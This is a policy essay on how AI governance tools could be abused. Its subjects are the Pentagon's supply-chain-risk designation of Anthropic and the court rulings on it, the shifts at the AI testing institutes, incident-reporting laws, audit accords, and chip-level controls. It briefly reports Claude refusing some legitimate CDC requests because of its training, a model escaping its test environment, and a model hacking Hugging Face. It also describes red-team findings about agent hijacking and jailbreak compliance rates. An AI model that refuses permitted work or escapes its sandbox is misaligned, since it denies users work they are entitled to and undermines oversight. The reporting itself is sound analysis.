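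In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

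Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too valuable to do without.

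Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk label on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The *Anthropic vs. DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* pointed out that, taken literally, this meant a defense contractor could not use Claude even in a customer service chatbot.

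Afterwards, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk assessment dated Monday, March 2. Hegseth formally designated the company under both laws on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

### Two laws about dangerous suppliers

Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it feared that a global technology industry would let enemies slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, gives the heads of federal agencies a similar power.

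| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year Congress passed it | 2010 | 2018 |
| Whose conduct it covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage information technology, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
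| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it beforehand. | The agency must give notice and hear the supplier first, unless the matter is urgent. |
| Less intrusive measures | Officials must find in writing that none is reasonably available, and tell Congress which they considered. | Officials must find in writing that none is reasonably available. |
| Where a supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |

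Both laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain sensitive work, including work through subcontractors, but neither lets it control what contractors buy for their other business. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, filed in support of the company, adds that the 2018 Act favours reducing a risk over banning a supplier outright.

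Because each law has its own route to court, Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9.

### Two rulings a month apart

| | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | The two social media posts and the designation under section 3252 | The designation under section 4713 |
| Why the Pentagon acted | It wanted to punish public criticism. | Anthropic had refused a contract term. |
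| Whether Anthropic fits the definition | No, because arguing openly over a contract is not covert sabotage. | Yes, because the definition does not depend on motive. |
| Whether Anthropic got a fair hearing | No, because nothing was urgent enough to justify acting first. | Yes, because it got prompt notice and could contest the decision afterwards. |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly every claim. | The designation stands. |

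Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, relied heavily on Michael's memo. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was dealing with the Pentagon in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have done the same anyway. Lin thought it had failed, because officials who really feared sabotage would hardly have threatened to declare Claude essential to national security, kept negotiating after the designation, or discussed working with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model.

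The technical argument also failed. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced undisputed evidence that it cannot reach a model running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version before anyone uses it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could try this, and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

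Lin also found procedural failures. Hegseth had declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record contained no discussion of alternatives. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from the official negotiating the contract. The government called these errors harmless, but conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for forbidding contractors to do other business with Anthropic. Lin rejected one of Anthropic's main claims, that the president had exceeded his own authority, and she left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

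The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. Anthropic trains Claude to follow principles the company wrote, and this training had sometimes made Claude refuse tasks from government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the terms of use allowed Claude's role in an overseas military operation. In the majority's view, the refusals and the dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

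Katsas read the definition of a supply-chain risk broadly. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical article by a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, he took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. On that reading, neither word implies bad intent, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it."

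Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception, and that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable would be a security risk. Many software companies could then qualify because of their ordinary license terms. She did not decide whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech, because she had already concluded that the law did not authorize the designation.

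### What moved the Pentagon

The two courts drew opposite conclusions about motive from nearly the same timeline. In the majority's account, quoted at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a large contract even though the company had argued publicly for limits on AI since its founding. Negotiations continued after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only after he finally rejected its terms.

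This is good evidence that criticism alone did not provoke the Pentagon. But Lin pointed out that the same two restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, so the restrictions alone did not provoke it either. In his statement of February 26, Amodei both refused to sign and publicly criticized what the Pentagon wanted, so the dates can't show which of the two mattered. A company that had refused the same clause in private would make a better comparison, but neither ruling describes one.

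A quarrel about one contract term could easily lead the Pentagon to drop a supplier, but it does much less to explain a response as broad as an order to every civilian agency or a ban on contractors' private dealings with the company. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower designation, so the court's explanation is more plausible for that decision than for the whole episode. Hegseth's post had mocked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", but Katsas wrote that such language seldom helps a court judge whether an official action is lawful.

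### Relying on a supplier the military distrusts

The government has a case even if Anthropic is not a saboteur. A commander who has planned an operation around an AI system needs to know that it will work, and a supplier with strong views about warfare may develop new objections. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Michael said Anthropic had told officials at a December meeting that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

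The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, makes the argument in more general terms in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It says that officials who answer to the president and the public should make decisions about war, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter an important technology creates a risk for the military even if it means no harm. This weakens the idea that companies are a good check on the state, since nobody elected Amodei to decide how the military fights.

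There was little evidence that Claude had failed the government. Claude refused some requests from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. After an Anthropic executive asked another contractor about Claude's role in the overseas operation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Neither incident is close to sabotage, but they show that a model's training can interfere with a user's work without anyone at the company intending it, and testing beforehand may not catch every case.

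Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a government that distrusts a supplier can stop buying from it. The government answered that Claude might still reach military systems through other contractors. That concern is reasonable, and section 4713 explicitly covers subcontracts. Lin objected that Michael's memo never mentioned this concern and that ordinary procurement rules already seemed to allow the government to keep out a risky subcontractor. Even Lawfare, which thought the designation unlawful when Hegseth announced it, accepted that using Claude raised some concerns about Anthropic's reliability as a supplier. Those concerns are a much better reason to keep Claude out of weapons and command systems than to tell the housing regulator to stop using it.

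### Seven months in court

The courts blocked the most sweeping measures fairly quickly. Twenty-seven days after the posts, on March 26, Lin temporarily stopped the government-wide ban, the ban on contractors' other business, and the designation under section 3252. Her final ruling came six months after the posts, on the day Hegseth's phase-out period would have ended.

The designation under section 4713 stayed in force throughout. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend it while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. The panel that issued this order included Henderson, who later voted for Anthropic. Judges who doubt a decision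 may still leave it in place for months if the country is at war.

The Pentagon reviewed its own decision and reaffirmed it on June 3, which led Anthropic to file a second petition (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). After losing in September, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The court had not yet answered on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, noting that since 2018 the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases. Observers also expected the government to appeal Lin's August ruling (Axios, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

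Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, including 50 to 100% of what it earned from defense contractors and similar clients. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work on a Food and Drug Administration contract. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue was still growing in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company. Customers may still leave despite that protection. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

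A large company can afford two federal lawsuits, but ACT (2026), a trade association for app developers, told the California court that small contractors lack the money to replace their software whenever a supplier "falls out of favor with the current administration". Other AI companies could avoid being designated by agreeing to whatever the Pentagon asks. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. If the episode makes those suppliers less likely to raise any, that effect will not come before a court.

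Having two laws also helped the government. If courts have a 70% chance of striking down each of two similar orders, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that both orders fall is only 49%. Anthropic won convincingly in California but still could not get new defense contracts, because the Pentagon needed to win in only one of the two courts. President Trump had relied on overlapping laws in the same way when he replaced his emergency tariffs.

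### Whether officials repurposed the laws

According to Lin's March ruling, the government had never before applied the supply-chain-risk label to a domestic company. In her view, Hegseth used a law about hostile infiltrators to punish a critic, which would be a clear case of repurposing. The D.C. Circuit majority saw the designation as an ordinary use of a broadly worded law. Whether it counts as an abuse of power therefore depends on which reading one accepts.

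The wording of the two laws probably affected the outcomes, since the Pentagon lost under the law about an "adversary" and won under the law about "any person". This supports the earlier point that a vague or improvised power is easier to challenge than a clearly authorized one. But the wording doesn't fully explain the difference, because Henderson read the broader law and still reached much the same conclusion as Lin. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when the records of Congress's debates point to different threats. An AI law meant only for dangerous models or malicious developers should therefore include danger or malice in its definition, because judges may not infer it from the law's history.

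If Michael's mistake about Claude was sincere, better technical advice might have helped. An engineer from a testing body could have quickly told him that Anthropic had no way to switch off a model running on the Pentagon's own systems. But if Lin is right that the memo was a pretext, Pentagon officials would have had a reason not to ask, because the answer would have undermined the memo.

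## Testing bodies and reporting channels under a different controller

Officials can misuse a testing body by hiding what they know, publishing only the parts that suit them, or passing information to someone who has the power to act. Its powers still seem much safer than those the Pentagon used against Anthropic, because it cannot ban a supplier or switch off a model. Winter and Bullock count information-gathering, evaluations and whistleblower protection among the measures that are hard to abuse. They are mostly right about direct harm to citizens, since a testing body's files are about models.

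### What a testing body holds

Testers often see a model before the public does. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the testing framework the White House finalized in August lets companies submit a model up to 30 days before release. In that time, an official who wanted to favour one company could warn it about a competitor's launch, or delay the competitor by asking for another test. An official who cared mainly about beating China could cut the tests short. Companies can decline to take part, but one that hopes for federal contracts may not feel free to refuse.

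Testers also learn about dangerous capabilities, which is probably their most sensitive knowledge. A model that finds software flaws produces a list of ways into other people's computers. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that a June 2026 executive order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to form a clearinghouse with industry to find and fix such flaws. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it has a reason to leave some flaws unfixed. It reportedly exploited one in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, and warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen the tool it used. The tool appeared online in April 2017, and a month later other attackers used it to spread WannaCry, which disrupted hospitals across England. The NSA was able to cause this harm without any new legal power, simply by knowing about the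 flaw and keeping quiet.

Some testers work closely with company engineers, and the SAFE AI Act draft would put government evaluators inside the companies. People in these positions learn things that aren't in any test report, such as research plans or the names of employees who object to a government contract. The research plans would be useful to a national project. An official who disliked what a chatbot told people about the president could find out how the company trains it on political questions, then suggest changes in an unrecorded conversation. Companies can also influence testers, since a tester who hopes for a better-paid job at a company has a reason to be lenient with it.

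The American testing center has no legal authority to certify a model as safe, but a good rating from it would help a company sell to banks or hospitals. Officials could exploit this without falsifying anything. Suppose they test five models from companies that support the government and five from companies that criticize it, and two models in each group fail. If they publish only the critics' failures, readers will conclude from true information that the critics make worse models. The danger is greater if the definition of "safe" comes to cover political opinions, because a company could then lose its good rating over its model's answers about a politician.

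### How the American and British institutes changed

President Biden's administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the institute access to new models. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart published joint evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

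On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would keep much of the institute's work, including voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. It would also look for back doors in rival countries' AI systems, assess the state of international competition, and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That last duty made CAISI partly an advocate for the companies it tests. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) also described a greater focus on the potential of commercial AI.

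Britain had renamed its own institute four months earlier. Technology Secretary Peter Kyle said the new AI Security Institute would focus on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services, which made the government a possible customer of a company whose models its institute tests.

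| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the change | June 2025 | February 2025 |
| Work the government added | Rival countries' models, international competition, opposition to foreign regulation | Criminal misuse |
| Work it dropped or played down | "Safety" as the main stated aim | Bias and freedom of speech |
| Annual budget | About $10 million, both before and after | About eight times as much |
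| Publications since | Evaluations of Chinese models, then a halt in 2026 | Regular research and evaluations |

CAISI kept testing American models. In 2025 its engineers found an attack that could take over the computer OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was using and that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, and the public learned about it from the company.

That September, CAISI published a major report on the Chinese company DeepSeek. When CAISI's engineers used a common method of getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models they tested. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Lutnick cited the findings as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

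The move from publishing evaluations of American models to publishing evaluations of a foreign rival's models looks like selective publication, but it may instead be the only way to protect users. OpenAI repaired its agent after a private warning, whereas a Chinese company might ignore one from the US government. To tell which explanation is right, outsiders would need to know what problems CAISI had found in American models and whether the developers had fixed them.

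By the following year, outsiders could see much less of the center's work. ABC News reports that the government hired a new director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports. The White House then asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

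### When a new direction is legitimate

A new government can change an institution's aims without abusing its power. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and voters elected the party's candidate. If the institute had carried on as before, its unelected staff would have overruled those voters, which is the problem Chief Justice Roberts saw in independent agencies.

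Some people outside the administration accepted the change. In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation described a continuation of the institute's "core mission" with support from both parties. Carvao (2025) thought the government had kept its commitment to AI standards while shifting its emphasis from safety to secure innovation. But he found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick promised both to uphold national security standards and to stop them from limiting innovators. Kyle's government had also won an election in 2024. By keeping the institute away from speech, it removed one of the easier ways to misuse a testing body.

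This defense works well for the 2025 changes, which both governments announced and explained, but badly for what happened in 2026, because voters cannot approve or punish a change they are not told about. The center's remit did not require it to stop publishing, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the new arrangement.

American policy on political bias is harder to judge. In March 2025 Wired reported that new instructions to the institute's outside partners had removed references to AI safety and fairness and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In July the administration's AI Action Plan told CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and an executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of ideological neutrality. Each measure can reasonably be defended, but together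 they bring the government close to having one office measure political slant and many others use it to decide what to buy. That could give companies a strong reason to please whoever defines neutrality.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make it harder to abolish or redirect the center quietly. It would also have to specify what the center must publish and when, to prevent the center from going silent again.

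### Reports that only officials see

Developers know much more about their models than a testing body can discover in a few weeks, so governments also ask them to report. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent version of the reporting duty that President Biden had created by executive order under the Defense Production Act. Companies would have reported every quarter and answered follow-up questions, and the government would have kept the answers confidential. President Trump then revoked Biden's order, and the department never finished the rule.

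Some supporters of this modest proposal hoped it would lead to more. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described how the four American reporting duties of the time could expand. Notice of a training run could become a risk assessment, and later a request for permission. Companies that shared their own test results could later be required to accept independent tests, which regulators could eventually use to decide whether to allow a release. Reports on security could lead to strict security standards, and reports on data centers could lead to inspections. Belfield expected the early institutions to "generate their own internal incentives and pressures for closing loopholes".

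Belfield wanted this growth because he thought the risks would grow too, and he may well be right. But his plan shows why an assessment of how a bad controller could misuse a reporting channel needs to look beyond the channel's first year. A later government would inherit the companies' habit of reporting, the staff who read the reports, and an existing argument for further growth.

California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents and publish some of their safety policies.

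| Law | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury | An anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027 |
| New York, from January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | An annual report by the office |
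| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days for first reports, depending on the harm | No routine publication of individual reports |

These laws give several governments information about the same companies, so a president who wanted to hide an incident would have to persuade officials in Sacramento and Brussels too. This protection is fragile because California's emergency office can let a company comply by following an equivalent federal standard, even one that does not require reports to California. That would spare companies from filing duplicate reports, but it could also leave the federal government as the only American recipient.

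Employees need another place to report a danger if the official recipient is part of the problem. California's law protects certain employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company. It does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist, even if all of these have failed. Senator Grassley's federal bill would also protect reports to Congress. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, provides for a bad controller more explicitly than most laws do. It protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if there is good reason to think an authority is colluding with the wrongdoer.

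Reports sent to more recipients are harder to hide but easier to misuse. Suppose each recipient has an 80% chance of being trustworthy, independently of the others.

| Recipients | Chance that none is trustworthy, so all may bury the report | Chance that at least one may misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 49% |

The right number of recipients for an incident report depends on what it contains. A dishonest recipient can do little with the news that a model escaped its test environment. The main danger there is that nobody acts, so such reports should go to many people, including the public. But if a report includes instructions for making the model design a pathogen, even one bad recipient could be disastrous. Many incident reports contain both kinds of information, and a company can usually separate them by announcing publicly that something happened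 and giving the technical details only to officials.

Publication also affects what companies are willing to admit. A company that expects headlines may define an incident narrowly or avoid investigating a near miss. American pilots report their own mistakes partly because NASA removes their names. Removing names would protect AI companies less, because there are so few of them that readers could often guess which one had the accident. Delaying publication by several months might help, and the public could still check afterwards what officials had known.

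### The White House accord and its auditors

The White House has asked companies to report mostly to themselves. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business xAI signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary two-page document. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

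None of these layers gives the auditor's findings to the public or to a testing body. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump also said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, although CAISI's engineers had gotten into OpenAI's agent a year earlier.

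In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies voluntarily agreed to internal and external "red-teaming", in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Auditors under the 2026 accord instead check a company's controls, so they could truthfully report that a company follows all its procedures even if those procedures miss the danger. The 2023 promises were also hard to check. Of the 16 companies that eventually signed, 11 had published no evidence that they kept their promise to protect model weights.

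The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed to. By December 31, each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. It must have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The board committee should meet by the same day, though the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that companies "will aim" for this. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish. A committee that meets in January may therefore have no audit to read, and some of the standards it is supposed to review may be only days old.

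Each company chooses its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could review controls it helped design, or agree to leave out the worst risks. The problem is real, though Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards. If one auditor in five is lax, a company that interviews five has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of meeting at least one lax auditor. If someone else picks the auditor at random, the chance of getting a lax one is 20%.

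The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a similar reform on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when about 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that broke the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Random assignment might work less well for AI, because judging an AI company's controls is much harder than measuring air pollution and only a few firms can do it. But letting companies choose and pay their own auditors seems unlikely to work better for AI than it did in Gujarat.

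The government can't easily misuse the audits because it doesn't receive them. The accord leaves more room for abuse by companies, whose executives might ignore a warning that stays inside the company. Duball recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI disregarded staff concerns about cybersecurity months before one of its models hacked the company Hugging Face.

Because there is no agreed standard for a good audit, a hostile official in the administration could still use the accord's vagueness to accuse almost any signatory of breaking its word. One of the task force's vice chairs, Emil Michael, wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic could worry about how he would judge its compliance even if he intends nothing improper.

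### Features that make an information tool safer

The best protection against hidden results is a legal duty to publish them on a fixed schedule. Members of Congress noticed that CAISI had stopped publishing results only because it had published them before. The duty should cover every model above a published threshold and require the same tests for each, with instructions for causing harm removed from the published results. In the earlier example of ten models, readers would see the two failures among the government's supporters as well as the two among its critics.

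Testers should also have to tell the developer promptly about any flaw they find. This makes it much harder for an intelligence agency to save the flaw for its own use, and it has little downside for an honest government except in the rare case where the developer is the suspect. In those cases, the law could let testers go to a court or congressional committee first.

Reports are usually safer with a recipient that can't punish anyone than with a regulator. This is partly why NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, holds pilots' reports. For the same reason, testers should publish measurements and leave others to decide whether a company may release its model. However, companies may cooperate less with testers who can't offer them approval.

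Officials should collect as little information about people as possible. An incident report rarely needs to identify the users involved, and a government cannot later search for names it never received. Not collecting names protects people better than promising confidentiality, because a later legislature can withdraw the promise, as Congress did with census records in 1942.

These features do much less to stop a tester from passing a company's research secrets to a national project. Companies can reduce that risk by letting testers query a model without seeing its weights, its training data or the methods used to build it. But Forethought's audits for secret loyalties require access to a model's internals and training data. That access could also help a dishonest government copy the model or plant a loyalty of its own.

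## Compute registries and chip-level controls under a different controller

AI companies can keep research secrets from testers more easily than they can hide their chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips in buildings that use enormous amounts of power, and only a few companies make these chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of how governments could use these facts to oversee AI. Officials can count, withhold or take away chips because they are physical objects, unlike data and algorithms, which anyone can copy.

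### From sales records to a remote switch

The available tools differ greatly in how much they let a controller see and do. The table starts with the least intrusive.

| Tool | What the controller learns or can do | Worst plausible use |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Who owns how many advanced chips, and usually where | Officials seize the chips of companies that refuse to join a national project. |
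| Customer checks by cloud providers | Who rents large amounts of computing power, who owns those customers and what they say it is for | Officials press cloud providers to drop customers that work for the opposition. |
| Location verification | Roughly where each chip is now | Officials accuse a company of smuggling on the basis of doctored measurements. |
| Workload reports | When a customer trains or runs a model, and how big the job is | Officials learn that a critic is training a large model and raid the data center before it is finished. |
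| Remote limits or shut-off | The controller can slow or stop chosen chips. | The executive disables the chips behind an opponent's AI service, or those of a whole country during a trade dispute. |

Sellers already keep sales records, so building a basic registry mostly means collecting them in one place. Planners ask for one whether they want a slowdown or want to win a race. The registry shows where chips are but not how they are used, so the main danger is that whoever controls it could use it to confiscate the chips.

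*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes checks like those banks make, in which providers verify who a customer is, who ultimately owns it and why it wants the computing power. A provider could also count the hours of chip time each customer uses and flag those nearing a threshold, without looking at their data or code. Sastry and colleagues think that checks limited to direct buyers of very large amounts of computing power would put almost no burden on consumers' privacy. That seems right, but the resulting short list would include most of the organizations able to build a powerful model, and a government planning to take over the industry would want that list.

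Location verification relies on timing. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometers away. Several servers together can narrow the area.

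A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be congested. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that regulators could then treat the chip as though it were in a restricted country. This makes sense against smugglers, but it would let a dishonest official cast suspicion on any company with a poor connection. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that attackers could tamper with the servers' calibration so that regulators misjudge where chips are. The officials who run the servers could do the same.

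Workload reports can be fairly accurate without anyone reading a customer's files. A data center that serves users exchanges data with the internet all day, while one that is training a model mostly reads data stored on site. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, though researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who try to fool it. Suppose a general-purpose cloud runs 100,000 jobs, of which 1,000 are AI training, and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would correctly flag 950 training jobs and wrongly flag 4,950 others, so 84% of the flags would be mistakes. These mistakes would be a nuisance to an honest inspector, but a dishonest one could use any of them as a pretext for a search.

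Remote limits could work through offline licensing, in which a chip meters its own work and needs a new digital license after a set amount of it. Without one, the chip slows down or stops. Intel already sells some chip features this way. To stop owners from copying one license onto many chips, each license would carry the identification number of a single chip. But this precaution also lets whoever issues the licenses choose which chips to slow or stop. The controller could do this by not renewing a license, without sending a shutdown command. Buterin's emergency proposal avoids this selective control by making the weekly approval cover every chip or none.

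### The warnings of 2024

Sastry and colleagues devoted much of their last section to risks. Information about companies' computing could leak to rivals or foreign governments. Storing it centrally would attract thieves, and an intruder could use a remote kill switch to take control. They also noted that control over computing power was still fairly widely distributed, and that putting it under a central authority would bring the long-standing dangers of centralized power, including the suppression of dissent. An oppressive government that inherited a chip registry would know where its opponents could run a large model without its permission.

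*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary for general readers by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, more bluntly calls this kind of oversight a "double-edged sword" that could entrench authoritarian regimes, and adds that "some things are better ungoverned". The summary also acknowledges that several of the paper's 19 co-authors worked at OpenAI, and says that suspicion for that reason is healthy.

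The 2024 paper proposes five guardrails:

1. Leave ordinary chips and small-scale AI computing alone.
2. Use methods that protect privacy.
3. Reserve controls on computing for harms so large that nobody could compensate for them afterwards.
4. Review the thresholds and the lists of controlled technology at least once a year.
5. Write limits into law on what regulators may ask for and whom they may regulate, with the usual procedural protections.

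The first guardrail probably protects the most people. Sastry and colleagues estimated that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were data-center AI chips. President Biden's 2023 order set the threshold for customer checks at an amount of computing power that would have cost at least $100 million to rent, more than any university laboratory would spend.

But technical progress will push the threshold down, because each year developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. If that amount halved every year and prices stayed the same, a regulator tracking a capability that costs $100 million to develop today would have to watch everyone spending about $3 million five years from now. An honest regulator would then have a good reason to monitor hundreds of organizations that the original law did not cover. The exemption for small computers also gives little protection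 to the many people who use models that run in someone else's data center.

The annual review creates a similar problem. Regulators need it to drop rules that have become pointless, but a bad controller could use it to expand what the rules cover. A statute could let the regulator raise a threshold alone but require a legislative vote to lower it.

### Chips that outlast the government that ordered them

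O'Gara and colleagues recognize that chip-level mechanisms could help governments spy on citizens and suppress legitimate activity. They still recommend flexible designs, arguing that researchers cannot foresee every policy use and so can now be most useful by creating tools that governments and developers "can choose to use (or not use) in the future". This is the scenario-neutral argument applied to hardware, and it has the same gap, because they assume that democratic nations will set the rules and that government bodies are more likely than companies to pursue safety.

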